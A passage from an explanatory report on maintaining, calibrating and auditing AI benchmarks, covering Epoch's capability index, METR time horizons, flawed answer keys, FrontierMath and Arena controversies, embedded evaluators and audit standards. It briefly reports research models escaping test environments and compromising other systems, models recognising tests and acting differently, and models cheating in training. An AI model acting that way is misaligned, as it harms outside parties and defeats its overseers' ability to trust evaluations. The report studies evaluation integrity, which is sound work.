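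ARC-AGI separates models better if their abilities are close to 145, while WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range. The last row follows from the formula, because going from 20% to 80% always takes 2.77/*a* points.

Models with scores on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and another has scores on B and C, the fit can estimate how hard A is compared with C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end are of little use for estimating ability.

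The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places all other models relative to those two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that each update refits all the data together, so a model's index score can shift even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI may also revisit the two fixed points. Anyone who quotes an index score should therefore give its date.

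Two indexes with the same fixed points can still give other models different scores. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also sets those models at 130 and 150, but its other values differ from Epoch AI's. It uses a different set of benchmarks and includes human test-takers. It also treats each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model, whereas Epoch AI takes a model's best score on each benchmark.

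The harder problem is that one number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. *A Rosetta Stone* found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, but several fell short of them on GeoBench, a test with images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. The paper also warns that it probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because most models score near zero on them, and scores that low don't distinguish a hard benchmark from an extremely hard one.

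A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that the index leaves out models from before 2023, so it hasn't shown that its method still works when every benchmark is replaced. Adding older models and the now-saturated tests they took would be one way to check.

Distances on the scale are also open to dispute. Epoch AI says that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much, because a small step in score might reflect a large step in ability or the reverse. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of software task that a model could complete, as measured by METR. This link to an outside measure helps only if task length is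 itself a steady unit.

### METR's new tasks and old unit

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original method, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set it out, a model's success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes follows

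log-odds of success = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

The odds are even when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. If *α* is 4.2 and *β* is 0.6, for example, the time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. This is close to an item response model that uses human time instead of an abstract difficulty. In principle, METR can therefore replace every task and keep the same unit, as long as it times people on the new ones.

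In January 2026 it replaced part of the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, with 73 added, 15 removed and 53 updated. METR mostly removed or changed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. It retested some older models, which can serve as anchors:

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
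|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The leave-one-out check gives mixed results on these figures. Converting Opus 4's new score using its neighbours, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, gives 82 minutes, close to its old estimate of 86. Converting GPT-5's new score using o3 and Opus 4.5 gives 185 minutes, compared with an old estimate of 138. That difference could be chance, since the margin of error on GPT-5's old estimate ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

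The changes also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer ones mostly rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It could retest only 14 of the 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

METR had also moved to a new harness, Inspect, which could have caused some of the changes. To separate this effect from that of the changed tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse with Inspect, but METR attributes only a small share of the overall changes to the new harness. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still offers both versions of the estimates.

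Models soon outgrew the enlarged suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model failed few of the suite's tasks.

METR's next update, in November, added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new chart shows some abilities still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR still rates tasks by how long they take people, so a model tested on the new tasks can be placed on the same scale as GPT-4.

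The update also includes work that people have to judge. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. A time horizon requires a clear success or failure, so it is harder to apply to such work.

### Is an hour always an hour?

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the January suite's 228 tasks with results from 26 models. They let difficulty follow a curve as the time a human needs increases, instead of assuming that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

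This matters for renewal because nobody can know in advance how the curve continues. If 30-hour and 100-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI, time horizons could rise sharply after a small improvement in models. If difficulty rises steeply instead, time horizons could stall while models keep improving. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing the curve along with the time horizons, so that readers can see where the unit is uneven.

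The human times are uncertain too. METR measured them for only five of the January suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were less stable. If METR's timed workers were systematically faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, every time horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

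An error of that kind shifts the whole chart up or down without changing the trend, but an error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger workers, but could not test this without more data. If METR did, an "hour" on the new long tasks is more work than an "hour" on the old short ones, and models have improved faster than the chart shows.

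Measuring more human completion times would help, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not including the work of writing the tasks.

### When should a benchmark retire?

Renewal is not always worth the cost. San Joaquin and colleagues propose seven reasons to retire a benchmark, fully or in part:

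| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores on MMLU and GSM8K leave little room for improvement |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked answers |
| Statistical bias | Most test cases are harmless, so a detector that calls everything harmless scores well |
| Labelling errors | Reviewers found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked |
| Obsolete task | BIG-bench gives making words from jumbled letters as much weight as causal reasoning |
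| Outdated assumption | "Needle in a haystack" tests ask for one fact from a long text, while real searches often combine several |
| Changed meaning | Social conventions shift, and old labels no longer fit |

The proposed procedure for retiring a benchmark has three stages. First, the maintainer regularly reviews scores, published criticism and user feedback, then decides whether removing or correcting some tasks would be enough. A partial fix is often possible when questions have leaked, but an obsolete task or an outdated assumption usually calls for full retirement. Second, the maintainer publishes a report with the evidence, a timetable, any replacement, and instructions for interpreting old scores. Third, the maintainer announces the decision where the benchmark first appeared, marks the benchmark in catalogues, much as journals mark retracted papers, and contacts important users directly.

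Some benchmarks no longer have a maintainer, so the framework also lets governments, industry groups or public-interest groups retire them. An outside body would have to accept appeals, name a contact person and set a deadline for a decision. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest, for example, that the EU's AI Office could keep a list of retired tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Companies that sell models in the EU would then have to update their documentation.

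The procedure would have improved OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified, because users with a list of the faulty tasks could have dropped those tasks and kept the rest.

The criteria are harder to apply than the procedure because San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether MMLU's error rate calls for corrections or retirement. The answer can also depend on the user, since a saturated test such as the repaired SWE-bench Pro may still help someone choose between cheaper models. San Joaquin and colleagues partly address this by recommending separate lists for different uses.

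### Why developers neglect upkeep

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built AI safety benchmarks on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Only one updated his benchmark regularly. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

The developers who did not update their benchmarks knew that benchmarks become less useful over time, but they lacked time, money and a reason to do the work. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. Another needed new mental health data, which is hard to get. The developer who did make updates assumed that models would learn any published question almost immediately, so he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date and treated writing questions as a recurring cost.

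Those who worked in industry said they evaluated their own companies' products with internal tests rather than published benchmarks. They kept adapting these tests using user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A company has a direct reason to maintain such tests because it uses them to make decisions, but outsiders rarely see them. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on who uses public benchmarks and pass it on to the benchmarks' makers.

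Five interviews are too few to tell us how common neglect is, especially since Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional networks and social media. The reasons are plausible, though, since maintenance is hard to fund in general.

Safety benchmarks also have to keep up with changes in the world they describe. Sometimes only the examples change, so the maintainer can add new cases and keep the old labels. One developer mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older set of harmful health claims would not include.

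Sometimes the concept being measured changes, which researchers call *concept shift*. What counts as hate speech or a harmful stereotype differs between communities and over time. One developer suggested that people's expectations of a model also change as they use it, so the technology can alter what "safe" means. Experts may also disagree at any given time. Because clinicians disagreed about what counts as harm, the developer of the mental health benchmark needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling.

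If a suite broadens its definition of "harmful", a model can give the same answers as before and get a worse score. A maintainer who has saved the old answers can grade them under both definitions to measure how much of the change in score comes from the definition. When an old model and a new one are graded under the same definition, any difference between their scores comes from their answers.

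## Who checks the suites and the scores, and how independent are they?

When a benchmark's makers stop maintaining it, other people have to find its mistakes. Outside auditors can examine the tasks, the scores or how a developer tests its models.

| What the auditor checks | What the auditor needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The questions, answers and graders | FutureHouse's review of Humanity's Last Exam |
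| Scores | Use of the model | Epoch AI's test of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath |
| The developer's process | Access to staff, records and unreleased models | METR's work inside Anthropic |

The more an audit depends on the developer's cooperation, the harder it is for the auditor to stay independent. FutureHouse could download the exam and publish whatever it found, but METR needed Anthropic's invitation to get access to the company.

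### Checking the answer key

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reviewed the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used both its own agent, Crow, and independent experts. Published research contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation.

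One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

FutureHouse blamed the way the makers chose questions, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Question writers first tried each draft on several leading models, and only drafts the models answered incorrectly went on to human reviewers. The makers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 drafts reached the reviewers.

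This filter concentrates errors, because a model that gives the right answer appears to fail when the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 drafts had wrong keys and the models appeared to fail all of them. Those 3,500 drafts would make up 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The reviewers did not have to verify answers that would take more than five minutes to check, so they probably missed many of these errors. The makers also gave authors a strong incentive to keep trying by offering $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

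In a later revision of their paper, Phan and colleagues replied with their own audits. They had experts check 300 questions, removed or rewrote questions with similar faults throughout the exam, and then had another 300 checked. Experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4% of the questions in the second sample. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, they disagreed with about 18%. That rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which the exam's makers consider close to FutureHouse's method. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how many experts have to object.

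The makers also argued that some answers draw on authors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. This is a good defence when no paper supports an answer, but a weaker one when papers contradict it.

Both sides had a stake in the result. FutureHouse promotes the idea that AI can check scientific claims, and the exam's auditors were working at Scale AI, one of the exam's two owners, when they did the audit. Even the owners' figure is serious, because if it holds for the whole exam, experts would dispute about 385 of the 2,500 answers, roughly four times as many as FutureHouse had found in two subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions. The exam's makers announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they will keep correcting.

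For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), a more systematic review, Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions from each of the MMLU exam's 57 subjects. Reviewers first asked whether the question and its options were clear. If so, they looked for the correct answer and recorded whether the answer key was wrong, several options were right or none was. Maintainers can use these labels to choose a repair. If the key is wrong, they only need to regrade old answers, but they have to reword an unclear question and run it again.

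The error rate was 6.5% overall but varied widely between subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors, so a model's virology score meant very little. MMLU's makers took most questions from existing exams and practice materials and did not select for questions that AI models got wrong, which may be one reason the overall error rate was lower than in Humanity's Last Exam.

Anyone with the expertise can audit public tasks this way, as outsiders did with SWE-bench Pro. Auditing held-out tasks also requires the maintainer's permission to see them.

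### Running the test again

A developer's score can be wrong even when the answer key is correct. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis check scores by running many of the major models themselves. As the Evaluation Cards data showed, most results never get such a check.

The best-known discrepancy comes from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take specialists days. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its forthcoming o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, when no other model had passed 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%.

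Chance can't explain a gap of that size. The margin of error would be about 3 points on the 290 problems Epoch AI used, and about 6 points on the earlier set of 180 that it thought OpenAI might have used. Epoch AI suggested that the gap might come from the different problems, or from OpenAI using a better scaffold or more computing. The model had also changed. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, had tested the December version and confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products.

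OpenAI's figure could therefore have been accurate for the system it tested, but it was a poor guide for customers, who couldn't use that system. An outside test of the released model is more useful to them, but the result often arrives only after journalists have repeated the developer's figure.

Outside testers can also underestimate a model if they use a weak scaffold or set a low limit on its output. A second run can't correct for contamination. If a model has memorised the answers, it will give them to both testers, and their matching scores may look like confirmation.

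### Auditors inside the company

An auditor would have to search the training data to find out whether a model trained on a benchmark, and would need the developer's internal records to find out how many versions it tested before publishing the best score. Outsiders have had access to neither the data nor the records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

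The lack of access matters most for safety tests. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified this.

Outside safety testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late:

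- A model can cause harm while the company is using it internally, long before release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of the model.
- Models can recognise a test and may behave differently because of it.

Apollo Research has since become one of OpenAI's assessors, so it had an interest in making this case. That interest doesn't weaken the first two points, which no test of a finished model can address.

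In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun hosting a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its conclusions but can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

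On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

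Anthropic soon used its right to redact. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators say they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the report, a much broader category than trade secrets.

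METR had secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't weigh the hidden evidence for themselves, which matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

One detail that did become public shows what an insider can add. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two but it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.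 The public statement was literally consistent with the estimate, so only someone who had read both versions could have noticed how much doubt it left out.

### Is access enough?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* appeared in September 2026, before the first embedded team had reported. The article is about how to make sure that the results of such access are useful. METR's November report illustrates the objection in its title. Six people may have seen enough to reach a well-founded conclusion, but everyone else has to rely on their judgement.

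Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes one way for embedded evaluators to use their access to produce evidence. The developer makes a specific claim about safety, the evaluators try to verify or falsify it, and they publish the result. The same method could work for benchmark scores. A developer might claim that its training data contained none of the official fixes for SWE-bench Pro. An embedded evaluator could search the data for them and report how many it found, without revealing anything else about the data. Readers would learn more from that count than from a statement that the evaluator had "reviewed contamination".

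Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore the findings in their decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous work, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. A fixed schedule would make it harder for a company to delay an unwelcome report quietly, because readers would notice it was missing.

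Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that in evaluation, expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

External evaluations also have to protect both parties' secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers want to protect their models and evaluators their held-out tests. An evaluator who runs private tasks on a developer's computers may expose those tasks to the company that would gain most from training on them.

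### Who pays the auditor?

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to reconcile with this. Anthropic is paying Accenture to embed evaluators, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

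Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there is no settled system for funding such evaluations, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

An unpaid evaluator can still depend on a developer. METR has said in the past that it accepts free access to models and computing credits, but no payment for its evaluations. Evaluators who test unreleased models need developers to keep giving them access. The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* gives the example of people at evaluation organisations who worry about losing access if they speak out.

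METR's record suggests that this pressure doesn't always succeed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. One case can't show how a company would react to a finding that threatened a major product launch.

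METR said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its role has clearly grown since then, but the caution is still useful. In most industries, companies under audit have less say than AI developers do over what an auditor may see and publish.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Conflicts of interest can also affect the benchmark itself. Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions to nearly all of them, but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch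 AI admitted that it should have insisted on more openness.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying several scaffolds on the problems and keeping the one that scores best. Rivals without access to the problems couldn't do the same, so their scores weren't fully comparable with OpenAI's, even if everyone behaved honestly.

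As a safeguard, Epoch AI withheld the solutions to 50 problems. A much lower score on those than on the rest would suggest cheating. But with so few problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so this check could catch only a large difference.

Epoch AI later published the 10% score for o3, which embarrassed its funder. This is decent evidence that the funder did not control the results. Even so, earlier disclosure would have been easy and would have let the mathematicians make an informed decision about whether to take part.

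### Arena and its customers

Arena has a different conflict of interest, because the developers it ranks also buy its evaluations. Before Arena launched its paid service, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) had already accused it of favouring large companies. Arena had let some developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from users' votes, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers can use these data to train models that suit Arena's voters.

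Testing many versions can raise a rating in two ways. The first is luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 5 points, the highest-rated one would appear about 10 points better than it was. This advantage shrinks as the chosen version collects new votes after its release.

The other advantage lasts. If the versions differ in how well they please voters, the developer can pick the one that pleases them most, and it will keep scoring well as new votes come in. This may be harmless if customers want the same things as Arena's voters, but it distorts the ranking if the chosen version wins only by being chatty and flattering, or if customers receive a different model from the one ranked.

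In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation did very well on Arena, but Meta released a different version for download. That version ranked only about 32nd when Arena added it. Arena then tightened its rules.

In its reply to the paper, Arena disputed some of the figures and said Singh and colleagues had undercounted open models. It argued that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024 and that every developer could submit more versions. It agreed to reconsider how it chooses which models to show voters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, so they had an interest too.

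Arena's point about equal rules is only partly convincing. A large company can afford to build 27 versions of a model and a university group can't, so the same rule for both still favours the company. Arena could remove much of the advantage by publishing every private result, or it could print the number of versions tested next to each rating.

### Companies that sell practice and own the exam

Some benchmark owners also sell training data to AI developers. Scale AI, which co-owns Humanity's Last Exam and made SWE-bench Pro, sells data to developers including Meta, which bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Mercor, which made the APEX-Agents benchmark of professional work, supplies developers with experts who write training tasks.

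A company that runs a benchmark and also sells training tasks benefits when models do badly on its test, because a low score shows customers what they could pay to improve. It can then sell them similar tasks, written by the same experts, without leaking any test questions. Training on these tasks would raise a customer's score faster than its models' general ability. The company also has little reason to publicise errors in its own benchmark, although Scale AI's staff did help repair SWE-bench Pro after others exposed its faults.

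There is no public evidence that a data company has sold its own test questions, but readers can't rule it out because contracts between data companies and developers are usually secret. The benchmark's owner could help by disclosing which of the ranked developers buy its data and whether the same people write both the test and the training tasks.

### The case for letting companies own tests

Without industry funding, many of the most useful tests might not exist. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and for the review that produced SWE-bench Verified, which it released for everyone to use. Few universities could pay for several hundred original problems from research mathematicians, or for regular runs of a test as expensive as PaperBench.

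Companies also have expertise that is hard to find elsewhere. Their engineers know how models cheat because they see it happen in training. Companies also know which tasks customers bring to a model, which outsiders have to guess. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench depended partly on running models many times and reading what they did, which is much easier for the company that makes the models.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a benchmark to test how accurately leading AI models answer questions, including political ones. It asks the models the same questions every day and checks, among other things, whether the answers are factual, current and consistent. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity promises to publish the results in full. Full Fact doesn't make AI models, so it has no product of its own to favour, but daily testing and expert annotation need steady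 funding, which charities often lack.

Industry ownership of a benchmark is therefore easier to defend than keeping that ownership secret. A developer can pay for a good benchmark as long as somebody else holds the private tasks, runs the official tests and has the right to publish the scores. In FrontierMath's first months, OpenAI paid for the problems, held most of the solutions and announced the most important result itself.

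### How the computer industry handled this

Computer makers had similar arguments in the 1980s, when each published database speeds from tests that it had adapted to suit itself. In 1988 several of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to set common rules. Publishing a result on one of its main benchmarks involves four steps:

1. A company runs the benchmark on its own system and hires an auditor whom the TPC has certified.
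2. The auditor checks that the run followed the rules. For example, the database must not lose completed transactions if the power fails.
3. The company publishes a full disclosure report with its settings, the price of the system and the auditor's letter.
4. Rivals have 60 days to challenge the result.

The company pays the auditor, just as Anthropic pays Accenture, but here the TPC decides who may be an auditor and what the auditor has to check. An auditor who was too lenient would risk losing their certification, and with it the business of every other company.

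This system did not stop companies from gaming the test. In 1993 a research firm accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database only to improve its score on a TPC benchmark. Oracle denied it, but the TPC soon banned "benchmark specials", features that exist to win a test and have little use outside it. The Maverick version that Meta entered on Arena is clearly similar.

MLPerf relies on competitors, not hired auditors, to check results. Entrants submit their code and logs along with their results, then spend several weeks examining each other's work and can object to anything that seems to break the rules. Companies fix or withdraw faulty results before MLCommons publishes the final set. Entrants in the inference tests, which measure how fast a system runs a trained model, must also run additional checks. One of these tests whether a system saves time by storing answers to repeated questions.

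Peer review works well here because the reviewers are experts with a strong reason to find a rival's mistakes. It works less well against a trick they all use, since none of them gains by reporting it.

### What carries over to AI models?

Three parts of the older systems would transfer easily. An industry body could certify auditors and define their duties, which would address Anthropic's complaint that no standards exist. Developers could publish a full disclosure report with each score. A benchmark's owner could promise to answer formal challenges within a fixed time, which would help people like the outsider who reported unsolvable tasks in SWE-bench Pro and never got a reply.

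Contamination is harder to audit than speed. The TPC and MLPerf mainly measure speed on tasks that all entrants know in advance, so an auditor with the system, code and logs can verify most of what matters. A language model's score also depends on the data it was trained on months before the test. To check for contamination, an auditor would need access to that data, and no public benchmark requires developers to grant it.

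Competitors can't review each other's results on held-out tasks as they do in MLPerf. If OpenAI could inspect Anthropic's full logs from a private test, it could train on the questions in them. A neutral auditor would have to read the logs instead, which again raises the question of who pays the auditor.

Timing is another obstacle. MLPerf entrants can wait weeks for their results, but AI developers want scores on the day they launch a model. As a compromise based on the TPC's challenge period, a developer could publish its own score at launch and mark it as provisional until an auditor confirms it. Journalists would still report the first number, but a developer that expected an audit within 60 days would have more reason to get it right.

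### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a simpler rule, which needs no new institution. In an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an *audit trail*, a record of how people have checked the benchmark. The trail should accompany every score and contain:

- the results of manual reviews, including which tasks the reviewers removed;
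- hidden requirements in the tests, such as a function name that the task never mentions;
- the steps taken to limit leakage of the answers;
- the uncertainty that remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The second score would probably help readers most. The two imaginary models in the discussion of SWE-bench Verified scored 92% and 84% because one had memorised more of the answers to flawed tasks. Both solved 410 of the 418 sound tasks, so readers would see from the second score that the models tied at 98% and that the 8-point lead came entirely from tasks that OpenAI considered broken.

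Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate that score for real models without its unpublished list of flawed tasks.

The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks, which are even harder to check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for rivals and did not say what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a programming tool, have also promoted models with results from their own tests. A developer could keep such tasks secret and still state how many there are, who wrote them and what share an independent reviewer found faulty.

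The cost seems manageable. When Scale AI repaired SWE-bench Pro, engineers spent 404 hours judging the suspicious tasks. At $100 an hour, that is about $40,000. Writing and reviewing 100 new coding tasks might cost ten times as much. A volunteer project might struggle to pay even $40,000, but it could at least publish the errors that users report.

Enforcement is the proposal's weak point. A developer that leads a ranking has little reason to add information that might shrink its lead. Buyers have more leverage. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 heads of corporate IT that found they routinely use outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. If a few large customers refused to consider scores without an audit trail, developers would have a commercial reason to supply one.

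An audit trail can also be wrong. Reviewers approved all 82 of SWE-bench Verified's flawed tasks in 2024, yet a trail from that year would have looked excellent, listing 93 programmers, three ratings for every task and many discarded tasks. The trail therefore needs a date and new entries as models improve, because some faults become visible only when a model is good enough that nothing else would make it fail.

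## Can a popular suite become a formal standard?

Testers would have a stronger reason to publish audit trails if a formal standard required them. A *formal standard* is a document or test that a standards body, government or consortium adopts under a set procedure. A standard *test* gives everyone the same tasks and scoring, while a standard *method* specifies how to choose, run and report tests but leaves the choice of tasks open.

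Suppose a hospital wants software that summarises patients' records. Under a standard test, every supplier would report its score on the same 500 records. Under a standard method, each supplier could use its own records but would have to define what it measured, describe its settings and give a margin of error. The hospital could then check each supplier's claim more easily than most scores today, but it still couldn't rank the suppliers.

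Public bodies have mostly chosen to standardise the method.

### NIST's draft practices

The main American document is NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Apart from a glossary, it has three parts:

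1. *Objectives and benchmarks.* Testers decide what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that can tell them.
2. *Running the evaluation.* Testers plan the prompts, settings and number of attempts, track the results and look for bugs.
3. *Analysis and reporting.* Testers calculate the uncertainty, share the details and claim only what the results support.

Following the practices is voluntary. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) recounts. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House's framework for testing a more urgent risk, how well models can hack, is also voluntary. A voluntary document can still bind a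 supplier if a customer writes it into a contract.

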